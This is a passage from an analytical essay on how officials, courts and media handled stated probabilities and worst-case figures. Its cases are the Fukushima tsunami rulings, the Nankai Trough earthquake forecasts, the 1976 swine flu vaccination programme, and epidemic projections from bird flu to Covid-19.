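The criminal courts considered a very expensive measure, halting the reactors. Lawyers acting as prosecutors charged three former executives with negligence over deaths, including those of dozens of elderly people during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, and CNIC quotes the court's doubt that the forecast could be "considered objectively reliable". Another CNIC article, *The TEPCO Shareholders' Lawsuit*, describes the finding more narrowly, saying that the court found the forecast not reliable enough to justify halting the reactors and did not rule on other ways of preventing the accident.

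A 6% probability could justify waterproofing the rooms that held a power station's emergency equipment, even if it was too low to justify shutting the station down for years.

In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two remaining defendants, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, both former executive vice presidents (The Japan Times, 2025). The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died. According to Newsday, the court held that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami as large as the one that hit the plant.

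Evacuees also sued the state for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant. The Maebashi District Court held in 2017 that the tsunami had been foreseeable, and in 2020 the Sendai High Court found the state liable. In January 2021 the Tokyo High Court found the state not liable, for two reasons reported in Jiji Press' *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず* (2021). The judges thought the evaluation conflicted with what the civil engineers had published the same year, so the state could not have foreseen the tsunami from it. They also found that neither a sea wall nor waterproofing would have prevented the accident, because the real tsunami was so different from the one TEPCO had estimated.

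The Supreme Court ruled for the state in June 2022 in four cases, three of which the state had lost on appeal. According to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, the court still considered the tsunami calculation based on the evaluation reasonable. CNIC complained that the majority had evaded the central issue.

According to the summary in the Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*, the Tokyo High Court concluded in another case in January 2024 that the state was not liable whether or not the evaluation had made the tsunami foreseeable. The court could not find that an order from the regulator would have prevented the accident.

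The committee had forecast a different earthquake from the one that struck in 2011. In a note issued after the disaster under the same title as the 2002 evaluation, the secretariat of the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion admitted that its method had been unable to predict the 2011 earthquake. The plates had slipped across several regions that the committee had assessed separately. The A grade for size had applied only to another earthquake like that of 1896 and did not rule out a larger one.

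Defences planned for the forecast wave might therefore have failed against the real one. That is a good reason to deny damages, because a claimant must show that the missing precaution would have helped. But TEPCO could still have been wrong to go without the precaution in 2008, when the forecast wave was the one it had been warned about.

### How the Nankai Trough got its 80%

The Nankai Trough is about 800 kilometres long. At least nine great earthquakes, of roughly magnitude 8 to 9, have struck there since the year 684, most recently in 1946. Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) reports the government's worst-case estimate of 298,000 deaths and 292 trillion yen in economic damage.

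In 2001 the committee published separate earthquake probabilities for two parts of the Nankai Trough, and in 2013 it began publishing a single probability for the whole trough. This thirty-year probability was initially 60–70% and had reached about 80% by January 2025. The committee calculated it in two steps.

The first step used a "time-predictable" model, in which strain builds up between the plates at a steady rate until it reaches a limit and an earthquake releases some of it. A larger slip releases more strain, so the next earthquake should take longer to arrive. The committee estimated the size of each slip from records of how far the ground rose at Murotsu, a port in Kochi prefecture, in the earthquakes of 1707, 1854 and 1946. It used the 1946 uplift to calculate an expected wait of 88.2 years.

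The second step turned this wait into a probability with the Brownian passage time (BPT) model, which allows for random variation in the build-up of strain. It needs an average gap between earthquakes and a measure of scatter, α, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. If F(t) is the chance that a gap lasts no more than t years, the probability of an earthquake in the next thirty years, given that none has happened yet, is

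[F(t + 30) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

By January 2025, 78 years had passed since the last earthquake. An average gap of 88.2 years gives a probability of about 75% if α is 0.24 and 81% if α is 0.20, the two values the committee used. Fortune (2025) reported the result that month as 75–82%. The "about 80%" was therefore a rounded range that reflected only uncertainty about α, not any error in the uplift or in the time-predictable model.

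For most other trench earthquakes, the committee skips the first step and calculates the average gap from the dates of past earthquakes. At the Nankai Trough, the five gaps since 1361 average 117 years. With an α of 0.20, that average gives a probability of about 37% for the same thirty years. Choosing between 88 and 117 years therefore affects the probability far more than the choice of α.

The committee had calculated such a figure in 2013 and got 10–30%. After the 2011 earthquake, it had decided to take more account of uncertain data and competing interpretations, and it conceded that it could not say which method was scientifically better. But it put only the higher figure in the main text, mainly because the first edition had used the same method. It put the lower figure in the explanatory notes and updated only the higher one each year. Readers who saw only the headline figure could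 not tell that the methods disagreed.

Critics objected that the committee had ignored errors in the Murotsu records and had inflated the probability by using a special method for this trough alone. The Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?* adds that the old documents are ambiguous and that construction work may have altered the ground at the port. Another objection was that the BPT model treats every earthquake as releasing the same amount of strain, whereas the time-predictable model depends on the amounts being different.

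The special method also made it hard to compare regions. In 2009 the committee gave one type of earthquake off southern Sanriku a probability of 80–90%, using only the dates of past earthquakes. The same method gave the Nankai Trough only 10–30% in 2013, but the special method gave it 60–70%, so someone comparing that figure with Sanriku's would have thought the two risks fairly similar.

### The 2025 revision

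A 2024 paper by Hashimoto and colleagues estimated the error in the 1707 uplift and prompted the committee to reconsider. In the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), the committee now puts the uplift at 1.83 metres in 1707, 1.13 in 1854 and 1.02 in 1946, with standard deviations of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.06 metres.

The committee still finds that larger uplifts come before longer waits. In both 1707 and 1854, the earthquake raised the port by about 1.2 centimetres for each year until the next one, and at that rate the 1946 uplift implies a wait of about 83 years. But the rule can be checked against only two completed waits, and the uplift estimates have large errors. Based on the 1854 earthquake alone, uplifts within one standard deviation of the central estimate imply a wait after 1946 of between 57 and 154 years.

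The committee replaced the old two-step calculation with a single model that allows strain to build up irregularly and earthquakes to release different amounts of it. This removed the theoretical inconsistency. The STAR-E Project's *New developments in space-time earthquake forecasting and monitoring* (2025) traces the approach to studies published in 2002 and 2011.

The committee then used Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier knowledge with the data, to account for uncertainty in the uplift and the model's settings when calculating the probability. It ran 100,000 calculations and reported the range that contained 70% of the results. It also applied Bayesian statistics to the dates alone. After criticism from experts and questions in parliament, it put both results in the main text.

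| Evidence used | 30-year probability before the revision | Range published in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of past earthquakes and uplift at Murotsu | About 80% (2025), in the main text | About 60–90% or more |
| Dates of past earthquakes only | 10–30% (2013), in the notes | 20–50% |

Each range describes the uncertainty within one model, and 30% of that model's results lie outside it. The gap between the two ranges comes from the choice of model. Science Japan therefore warns against merging them into "20–90% or higher", which would look like the result of a single calculation. But a planner who needs one probability still has to decide how much weight to give each model, and the committee said it had no scientific basis for preferring either.

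The committee "strongly" recommended that national and local governments tell residents only that the earthquake was in Rank III, the highest of its danger categories, which starts at 26% over thirty years. A draft from the same month, also by the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, had merely recommended using the rank. Giving only the rank hid the uncertainty that the committee had made more visible. If officials had to give a number, the committee preferred the higher range, on the principle that people should act when in doubt.

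The committee put both ranges in Rank III, but the lower range starts at 20%, below the rank's 26% cut-off, so it fits the category less well than the advice implies.

Naoshi Hirata, the committee's chairman, told reporters that a real earthquake was "an unpredictable natural phenomenon", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025). Some coverage was less careful. The Nation's *Japan updates probability of Nankai Trough megaquake to as high as 90%* (2025) put the top of the higher range in its headline, though the article reported officials' statement that the risk had not increased. The headline also understated that figure, because the committee writes "about 90% or more" for 94.5% and above. Science Japan mentions reports of confusion in the areas the government has designated for earthquake measures.

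The committee saw no need to change existing plans, since the higher range included the old estimate of 80%. The government had revised its basic disaster plan on 1 July, almost three months before the new figures came out. It aimed to cut the worst-case death toll by 80% within ten years, and it added 16 municipalities to the designated areas, for a total of 723.

Many precautions would be worth their cost under either model. Suppose a programme cost 10 trillion yen and would prevent a fifth of the damage from an earthquake that would otherwise cause 292 trillion yen of damage. The programme would be worth its cost if the probability of the earthquake were above about 17%, which is below both ranges. But 292 trillion yen is a worst case. If a more typical Nankai earthquake did half as much damage, the threshold would rise to about 34%, and the programme would be clearly worth its cost on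 the higher range but not clearly so on the lower one.

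## The 1976 swine flu vaccination decision

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced that the United States would try to vaccinate its whole population against swine flu. Most of the experts behind the plan had rough estimates of the probability of a pandemic but did not share them, and officials told Ford that the probability was unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair*, which they wrote for Joseph Califano, the next administration's health secretary. They relied partly on interviews held after the programme had ended, so hindsight may have affected the private estimates they collected.

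### The evidence from Fort Dix

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey, began reporting respiratory illness, and one died after an overnight hike. Several had the Victoria strain, the usual flu of those years. But on 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine flu virus in four others, including the man who died. Scientists blamed a virus of this type for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies against such a virus.

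Neustadt and Fineberg count thirteen sick men and up to 500 recruits who caught the virus without falling ill, while *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* puts the infections at about 200. Either figure showed that the virus could spread between people, but investigators found no spread in the surrounding towns, at other camps or abroad.

Experts had good records of only three pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. Leading specialists assumed that a pandemic followed whenever the virus's surface proteins changed greatly, as they had in the strain found at Fort Dix. One of them, Edwin Kilbourne, also believed that pandemics came every eleven years and expected the next in about 1979.

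### What the experts privately believed

On 10 March the CDC reviewed the evidence with its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts. Everyone thought a pandemic was possible, and Kilbourne thought it very likely. Most of the others seem to have had figures between 2% and 20% in mind, but they did not compare them, so nobody at the meeting knew how widely their estimates varied.

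The argument they agreed on implied a much higher figure. Reuel Stallones, the dean of a public health school in Texas, summed it up: the new strain could pass between people, a pandemic had always followed a new strain, and for once there was time to vaccinate everyone. If that pattern were reliable, the probability of a pandemic would have been close to 100%. Members with 2% in mind evidently did not trust the pattern, and comparing figures would have exposed the disagreement.

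*Reflections*, the closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's study, explains why the experts did not state probabilities. They thought that a number based on personal judgement was unscientific, and that giving one to laymen was unprofessional and invited misunderstanding. David Sencer, the CDC's director, and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of having refused to give numbers to their superiors. Some of the experts whom the Atomic Energy Commission polled in the 1950s had also refused, for reasons similar to those of the 1976 experts.

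### From "strong possibility" to "will"

On 13 March Sencer finished a memorandum recommending that the government plan to immunize 213 million people in three months. The description of the risk changed several times as the memorandum went to the health secretary, David Mathews, and then to the White House.

| Date (1976) | Who described the risk | To whom | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most committee members | Nobody | 2–20% |
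| 13 March | Sencer | Mathews and the White House | "a strong possibility" |
| 15 March | Cooper's deputy, James Dickson | Mathews | "Unknown" |
| 15 March | Mathews | The budget director | There "will be a major flu epidemic" |
| 22 March | Health officials | Ford | Possible, with the probability unknown |
| 24 March | Ford | The public | "a very real possibility" |
| April | Cooper | Congress | "a strong possibility" and "a good likelihood" |

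Mathews's note also said that the 1918 virus was returning and would kill a million Americans. Neustadt and Fineberg could not tell whether he believed this or wanted to impress the budget director. They point out that he had merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and how severe it would be. If the virus had a 2% chance of spreading and, if it spread, a 2% chance of being as deadly as in 1918, the chance of both was 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

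Ford's announcement was milder than Mathews's note, and he admitted that nobody knew how serious the threat was. But he did not mention that most of the committee thought an epidemic was unlikely.

Cooper once came close to giving a figure when he offered "one to 99", which could mean either odds equivalent to a 1% probability or a range from 1% to 99%, which would mean he had no idea what the probability was.

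Officials later disagreed about who had raised the comparison with the 1918 pandemic. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the programme they ran and say the CDC deliberately played down the comparison until one of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. But the second "fact" in Sencer's own memorandum was that the virus was related to the one implicated in 450,000 American deaths in 1918–19.

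### Making the vaccine and giving it

Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. If the breeders slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, production could not restart for months. The government therefore had about two weeks to order a swine flu vaccine, but at least until summer to decide whether to inject anyone. In his memorandum, Sencer treated the two choices as one "go or no go" decision.

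Russell Alexander, a committee member from the University of Washington, asked on 10 March what evidence would make the committee stop preparing to immunize everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered, and Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer, who was chairing, chose not to pursue the question.

Sencer's main reason was that the vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, and air travellers could carry flu across the country in that time. Officials were also afraid of being blamed. One warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. At the White House, the deputy budget director, Paul O'Neill, saw no reason to make a busy president decide twice.

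*Reflections* argues that the government should have ordered the vaccine immediately but begun vaccinating only if a trigger agreed in advance was met, such as a second outbreak of a given size. More generally, officials should have decided what evidence would change their plan and what they would do instead. The chapter offers this as the next-best method for advisers who will not state probabilities. Whoever chooses the trigger still has to judge how much a second outbreak would raise the chance of a pandemic, but can do so without naming a percentage.

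A trigger is useful only if vaccination can keep up with the virus. In June the CDC argued that a pandemic strain would be widespread within two months, while immunizing the country would take two to three months. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and had supported the programme in March, now favoured stockpiling and wanted to train volunteers who could immunize a neighbourhood in a day or two. One sceptical state health commissioner thought he could have vaccinated his state in six weeks.

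The programme's pace partly supports the CDC's worry. About 6.4 million people received shots in the second week of November. At that rate it would have taken 23 weeks to reach 150 million, the most some CDC specialists had thought achievable. Sabin could fairly have replied that people would move faster in a visible epidemic.

Other governments chose differently on the same evidence. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and keep a small stockpile, and Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating half the population. The World Health Organization advised its members to wait and see, but *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) attributes that advice to the limits of what member states could do. The advice is therefore weak evidence that the organization thought a pandemic less likely.

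### Where the decision threshold lay

Some committee members did give their probabilities a few weeks later, anonymously, to Stephen Schoenbaum, Barbara McNeil and Joel Kavet for a 1976 paper, *The Swine Influenza Decision*. The three used the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. *Reflections* describes the exercise as a favour to a colleague, with no part in the government's deliberations, and says the scientists resented having to quantify their judgements.

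Sencer and Millar report the paper's main finding that the programme had the best balance of costs and benefits if it covered only people over 25. The government's field trials suggest a possible reason for an age limit. A single dose of one type of vaccine gave many children sore arms or fevers, and a single dose of the other type did not immunize them. If children need two doses, protecting each child costs roughly twice as much, so an epidemic would have to be about twice as likely to justify vaccinating them. Sencer and Millar object that young children are now thought to spread flu readily, so vaccinating them may also protect adults.

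A precaution is worthwhile when the probability of the harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would avert. Congress appropriated $135 million for the programme, which allows a rough estimate of this threshold for the whole population. Suppose the programme would have halved the deaths in a pandemic and the government was willing to spend $300,000 to save a life. The threshold is then 1.8% for a pandemic that would otherwise kill 50,000 people, just below the committee's private range, and 0.09% for one that would kill a million.

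The argument from 1918 therefore depends on how likely the virus was to be severe, which the experts had the least evidence about. If the chances of spread and of 1918-like severity were 2% each, the combined chance would be 0.04%, below the threshold for a million deaths. At 20% each, it would be 4%, more than forty times the threshold. Counting illness and lost work would lower both thresholds, and counting side effects would raise them.

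Waiting would have saved little money. Sencer had estimated that the vaccine would cost $100 million and everything else about $34 million. The stronger reasons to wait were the risk of side effects and the damage to the CDC's reputation if no epidemic came.

### Vaccination, side effects and suspension

Officials had hoped to begin vaccinating in July, but insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against a large and uncertain liability. Vaccination began on 1 October, after Congress passed a law to deal with the problem.

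On 11 October three people over 70 died shortly after receiving shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. The county and nine states suspended vaccination. The CDC explained only then that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. Without that figure, ordinary deaths had looked like evidence against the vaccine. CDC staff had expected coincidental deaths, but officials had not prepared the public, partly because they feared that fewer people would get vaccinated.

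By mid-December more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice the previous record for a flu season. Sencer and Millar put the number at 45 million. No pandemic had appeared. Investigators could trace every new human case directly to pigs except one in Missouri.

In late November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. More reports followed from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. The syndrome was thought to affect about 5,000 Americans a year, so a group of 40 million would have about 18 cases a week even without a vaccine. The CDC therefore surveyed neurologists in eleven states to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and the early results suggested a higher risk among the vaccinated.

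Some advisers doubted that the vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome. But because the CDC could not state the size of the risk on a consent form, the government suspended the programme on 16 December. The probability of a pandemic had also been unknown when mass vaccination began.

*Reflections* later estimated that the side effect killed about one in two million people vaccinated, or roughly 20 among 40 million. Suppose vaccinating those people in advance, instead of waiting for an outbreak, would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic. Considering only deaths, advance vaccination was justified if the probability of a pandemic was above 0.2%. The committee's figures in March were at least ten times that. By December, after ten months without an outbreak, the probability could well have fallen below 0.2%.

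### Would a stated probability have changed the decision?

Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that an "unknown" probability of a pandemic had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough to justify acting. He said no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the government had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

Stallones's account of the committee's reasoning also made the probability irrelevant. He drew a four-cell table showing a pandemic or no pandemic, with or without a vaccination programme. In his view, public health suffered avoidable harm only if there was a pandemic and no programme. If the programme has no drawbacks, any probability above zero justifies it, so 2% and 20% lead to the same choice.

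Both men were explaining themselves afterwards and had reason to present the decision as inevitable. But their accounts fit what officials did in March, and *Reflections* agrees that some positive response was certain by then. A range of 2–20% would probably not have stopped Ford from ordering the vaccine.

A numerical estimate could have made more difference later. The description "possible, with the probability unknown" was as true in July as in March, so it gave Ford no reason to reconsider. Suppose officials had started at 10% and thought that, if a pandemic was coming, there was an 80% chance it would appear somewhere by September. When none appeared, they should have lowered their estimate to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2%. If they had started at 2%, they should have lowered it to about 0.4%.

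Decision-makers might have continued with mass vaccination even then. In June, after three months without a new outbreak, most of the government's advisers reaffirmed it, and state officials said their plans were too far advanced to change.

Sencer and Millar still argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They compare the programme's $137 million direct cost with the "astronomical" potential cost of a pandemic. This is a good argument for making the vaccine, which *Reflections* accepts could begin at the first hint of a killer virus, but a weaker one for vaccinating people before a second outbreak, because a false alarm could make the public less willing to believe the next warning. Sencer and Millar themselves call the decision to begin immunization "worthy of serious question and debate".

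The absence of a pandemic does little to settle the argument. There was a 98% chance of no pandemic if the true probability of one was 2%, and an 80% chance if it was 20%, so the outcome favours the lower figure by only about 1.2 to 1. But if Kilbourne's "very likely" meant 80%, the outcome favours 2% over his estimate by almost 5 to 1. The criticism in *Reflections* does not depend on the outcome, since the chapter argues that making the vaccine and waiting for a trigger would have served the country well even if swine flu had returned.

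## Worst-case figures in epidemics, from bird flu to Covid-19

In 1976 American officials warned of a flu pandemic without saying how likely it was. In more recent epidemics, officials and scientists have published figures for how many people could die or fall ill, usually without a probability. Journalists and critics have often treated these figures as predictions.

A forecast is what the forecaster expects to happen, allowing for how people and governments will react. A conditional projection holds only under its stated assumptions, and a reasonable worst case is a scenario for planning.

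Suppose a modeller calculates that a new virus would kill 10,000 people in a city that did nothing about it. The city's hospitals may adopt 10,000 deaths as their reasonable worst case. The modeller may expect only 1,000, because she thinks the city will close its schools. If a newspaper reports that she has predicted 10,000 deaths, it misstates what she expects.

### Bird flu in 2005

In September 2005 the United Nations appointed David Nabarro to coordinate its work on avian and human influenza. The H5N1 virus had killed dozens of people in Asia, all apparently infected by birds. ABC News' *How Many People Could Bird Flu Kill?* quotes Nabarro telling reporters that he was not at liberty to give a prediction, then saying that the range of deaths in a pandemic "could be anything from 5 to 150 million". According to The Irish Times' *WHO dismisses claim flu pandemic could kill 150m*, he thought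 the world's response would determine where in that range the total fell.

The next day the World Health Organization (WHO) gave a working forecast of 2 to 7.4 million deaths, and a spokesman complained of "obvious confusion", according to Dawn's *WHO backs away from forecast of 150m flu deaths*. He did not say that the forecast of 150 million was wrong. Fox News' *WHO allays bird flu fears revising epidemic predictions* reported that scientists' figures ranged from under 2 million to 360 million.

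The WHO's range was narrower, but it left out a repeat of the 1918 flu, which killed up to 50 million people. According to CIDRAP's *Scale of flu pandemic not predictable, WHO says*, the WHO had said earlier that nobody could predict the scale of a pandemic, partly because experts still disputed the death tolls of past ones.

Both ranges described the size of a pandemic if one happened, without giving the probability that one would. Most public health experts surveyed that year put that probability at around 10% over three years. H5N1 did not cause a pandemic in the years that followed, so nobody could compare either range with an outcome.

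### The 65,000 swine flu deaths of 2009

British officials had been planning for a flu pandemic that could kill 750,000 people. They assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those people would die, according to a planning document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence. For a population of 60 million, that gives up to 30 million cases and 750,000 deaths.

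The planners admitted that combining the two rates could mislead, because both were relatively unlikely to be so high at once. But 750,000 was not an upper limit. Another document in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence warns that much worse pandemics were possible. It also notes that the scenario did not account for any government response. In a third document, also published by the Inquiry, officials put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3–4% a year, but that figure covered pandemics of any severity.

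In April 2009 a new swine flu virus, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States. On 16 July Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, gave reporters planning figures for the first wave in Britain. *Time for concern, not panic* (Walsh, 2009), a blog post by the BBC's medical correspondent, listed all of them.

| Share of the sick who die | 5% of people fall ill | 10% fall ill | 30% fall ill |
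|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,100 deaths | 6,200 deaths | 19,000 deaths |
| 0.35% | 11,000 deaths | 22,000 deaths | 65,000 deaths |

Walsh expected headline writers to choose 65,000, and they did. Donaldson had called it a reasonable worst case, not a prediction, and The Independent's *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu* reported this accurately. Some other journalists were less careful, and people got the impression that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths.

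The figure of 65,000 required both rates to be at the top of their ranges. If each had a one in ten chance of being that high and the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in a hundred. The government published no such probabilities, so readers could not tell whether 65,000 was a serious possibility or a very remote one.

In September Donaldson cut the worst case from 65,000 deaths to 19,000, according to *Swine flu death estimate 'reduced by two-thirds'* (2009). In the table, 19,000 is directly above 65,000, so the change came from assuming a lower death rate among the sick. By March 2010, 457 people in the UK were known to have died of swine flu, about a seventh of the smallest figure in the table.

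The government asked Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, to review its response to the 2009 pandemic. Hine (2010), in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, found the response "proportionate and effective". But most of the people she asked thought the term "reasonable worst-case scenario" unhelpful, because it made the scenario sound fairly likely. She recommended that health departments reconsider the term and that a working group review how officials calculated such scenarios and used them in public.

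The modellers struggled at first because they did not know how many people had caught the virus. Many infections were too mild to notice, and many people were already immune. Once they had better data, they forecast the second wave very accurately, but officials never used those forecasts in public because they were still focused on planning figures. Hine wanted the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) to release its forecasts regularly. Each new figure would then be less newsworthy, and the public would see from the changes how uncertain the science was.

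Hine also thought ministers should choose openly between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most likely one while watching for signs that their forecast was wrong. The 65,000 figure had been useful for worst-case planning, such as deciding how much mortuary space councils needed, but families could not judge from it how worried to be. By August every region of England and Wales had a plan for handling that many deaths, whereas in May there had been concerns about whether some areas could handle 55,000.

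The term remained in use after her review. The *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) again based planning on a reasonable worst case in which half the population fell ill and 2.5% of those people died.

American advisers had a similar experience. PCAST's *Report to the President on U.S. Preparations for 2009-H1N1 Influenza* described 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths as a "plausible scenario". The trade magazine EHS Today ran the headline "President's Advisors Predict as many as 90,000 H1N1 Flu Deaths".

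### The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections for the Ebola epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) used a spreadsheet model that divided patients into three groups: those in hospital, those at home with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home with no effective isolation. Patients in the last group infected far more people than those in the other two.

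Cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days. Without further intervention or changes in people's behaviour, the model projected 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015. Meltzer and colleagues thought the true number might be 2.5 times the reported number, which raised the projection to 1.4 million. The two figures therefore allowed for uncertainty about underreporting, but not about whether the epidemic would keep growing at the same rate.

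The assumption about growth mattered more. The data ended in late August, 145 days before 20 January. Over that period, cases multiply by about 150 if they double every 20 days, but by only 28 if they double every 30 days. Meltzer and colleagues warned that trends could change and that it might be better to project only about three months ahead. When they tested the model on the first two weeks of September, it was within 9% of the reported cases in each country, but this was much easier than projecting to January.

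Meltzer and colleagues also modelled an improved response. If about 70% of patients were in hospital or safely isolated by late December, the epidemic would almost be over by 20 January. In a version that relied on hospital beds, each 30-day delay in starting roughly tripled the peak number of daily cases. These results supported the plan to build more treatment units, and they wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as the plan went ahead.

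*US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015* (Sheridan, 2014) correctly described the figure as a worst-case scenario. In its headline for *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014), International Business Times said the CDC had "predicted" 1.4 million cases, but the article reported that the agency's director, Thomas Frieden, was optimistic that this would not happen.

CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the agency's projections with the cases reported by 27 December. Liberia had 8,012 cases, against a projected 226,000. Sierra Leone had 9,409, more than the projected 7,600.

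The projection failed in Liberia, where weekly cases had peaked in mid-September, before the CDC published it. It may have frightened governments into acting and helped to bring in aid that kept cases falling, but it cannot have caused the peak.

### The Imperial College report of March 2020

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team published its best-known Covid-19 paper, *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. The team simulated individuals who could infect one another at home, at school, at work and elsewhere, and compared how the epidemic would develop under different policies.

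CEBM's *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020) gives a toll of about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody responded to the epidemic at all. It assumes that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 81% of the population would eventually catch the virus. With 510,000 deaths, that implies about 1% of infected people would die. The team did not include the extra deaths that would follow when hospitals became overwhelmed, although it expected demand for critical care beds to peak at over 30 times the supply.

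*Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* reports that varying the assumptions gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000 deaths without a response. The range is narrow because it covers only a few settings of one model. It does not account for people choosing to stay at home, because the scenario assumed they would not.

Another Imperial modeller had just argued that people would do that. Riley wrote *Mitigation of COVID-19 epidemics will likely fail* (2020) on 9 March for the government's modelling committee, SPI-M. The note examined what would happen if people cut their contacts as critical care filled up. The government was then planning "mitigation", which meant slowing the epidemic while immunity built up in the population. Riley thought mitigation would probably fail if people reacted that way, and preferred to try to contain the virus.

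The figure that got the headlines, 510,000 deaths, was for an epidemic in which the government did nothing, which it had never planned. The estimate for a policy like the existing one was more relevant to ministers. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) puts it at 250,000 deaths and The BMJ at 260,000, and both report that the health system would be unable to cope. The alternative was "suppression", which combined distancing by the whole population with isolation of cases, quarantine of their households and possibly school closures.

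On the day *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* came out, Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told people to avoid social contact. A full lockdown followed a week later. The government's web page for the paper says the modelling had informed policy "in recent weeks", so ministers knew about it before the paper was published.

### Checking a projection that people acted on

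Ferguson's team estimated that 510,000 people would die if Britain did nothing about Covid-19. Far fewer died in the first wave, but Britain had acted, so the death toll doesn't show whether the estimate was wrong or how many deaths the lockdown prevented. Some critics still concluded that the team had been wrong, and some defenders that the lockdown had prevented all the other deaths.

Another Imperial study later estimated that lockdowns and other measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths in eleven European countries by 4 May 2020, including 470,000 in the UK (Imperial BRC, *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, 2020). This estimate cannot show that the March projection was right, because it is the difference between deaths in a modelled epidemic and deaths in the real one. If people would have cut their contacts anyway, as Riley expected, the measures prevented fewer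 deaths than the study estimated.

Some parts of a projection can still be tested. Researchers can measure what share of infected people die, and can compare the projection's first few weeks with what happened before any response took effect. They can also compare the outcome with the scenario closest to what the government did. The March paper's best estimate for its strictest policy was 20,000 deaths over two years, with a range of 5,600 to 48,000. Britain's official death count passed 150,000 in January 2022. The comparison is not exact, because the government did not impose and lift restrictions as the team had assumed, and more infectious variants appeared. But on this evidence the paper's low figures, which received little attention, were much too optimistic.

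Critics who compare worst cases with outcomes tend to choose the top of the range. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* notes that in 2002 Ferguson and colleagues put possible deaths from BSE, or mad cow disease, at up to 150,000, and that only 177 people died. The 150,000 figure included a worst case in which sheep were also infected. For beef alone, the 95% interval was 50 to 50,000 deaths, which contains 177. A better criticism is that the range gave ministers little guidance, because its top was a thousand times its bottom.

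*The coronavirus response* criticizes how the March 2020 paper compared an epidemic with and without interventions. A do-nothing scenario is a useful baseline for modellers, but it can make almost any policy look successful.

### The chart of 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020 Johnson announced a second lockdown for England, to begin on 5 November. His chief medical and scientific advisers first showed slides. One had several curves for daily deaths that winter if the government imposed no new restrictions, and the highest peaked at about 4,000.

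In *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (2020), the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, objected that Johnson had cited a reasonable worst case, a scenario made for operational planning, without sharing the data and assumptions people needed to judge it. The government had published the sources for the slides three days late. The regulator wanted ministers to release a model's results, methods and main assumptions whenever they referred to it publicly.

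City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reported that the regulator also saw "potential to confuse the public". According to Parallel Parliament (2020), a minister told the House of Lords that one chart had contained a "presentational error", since corrected, but that its central case and the data behind the decision were right.

The highest curve was some weeks old by 31 October, a problem that publication alone would not have fixed. Anyone with the numbers could have checked its early part against deaths that had already happened. Infections were also levelling off. The Office for National Statistics estimated 45,700 new cases a day in England in the last week of October, down from 51,900 the week before.

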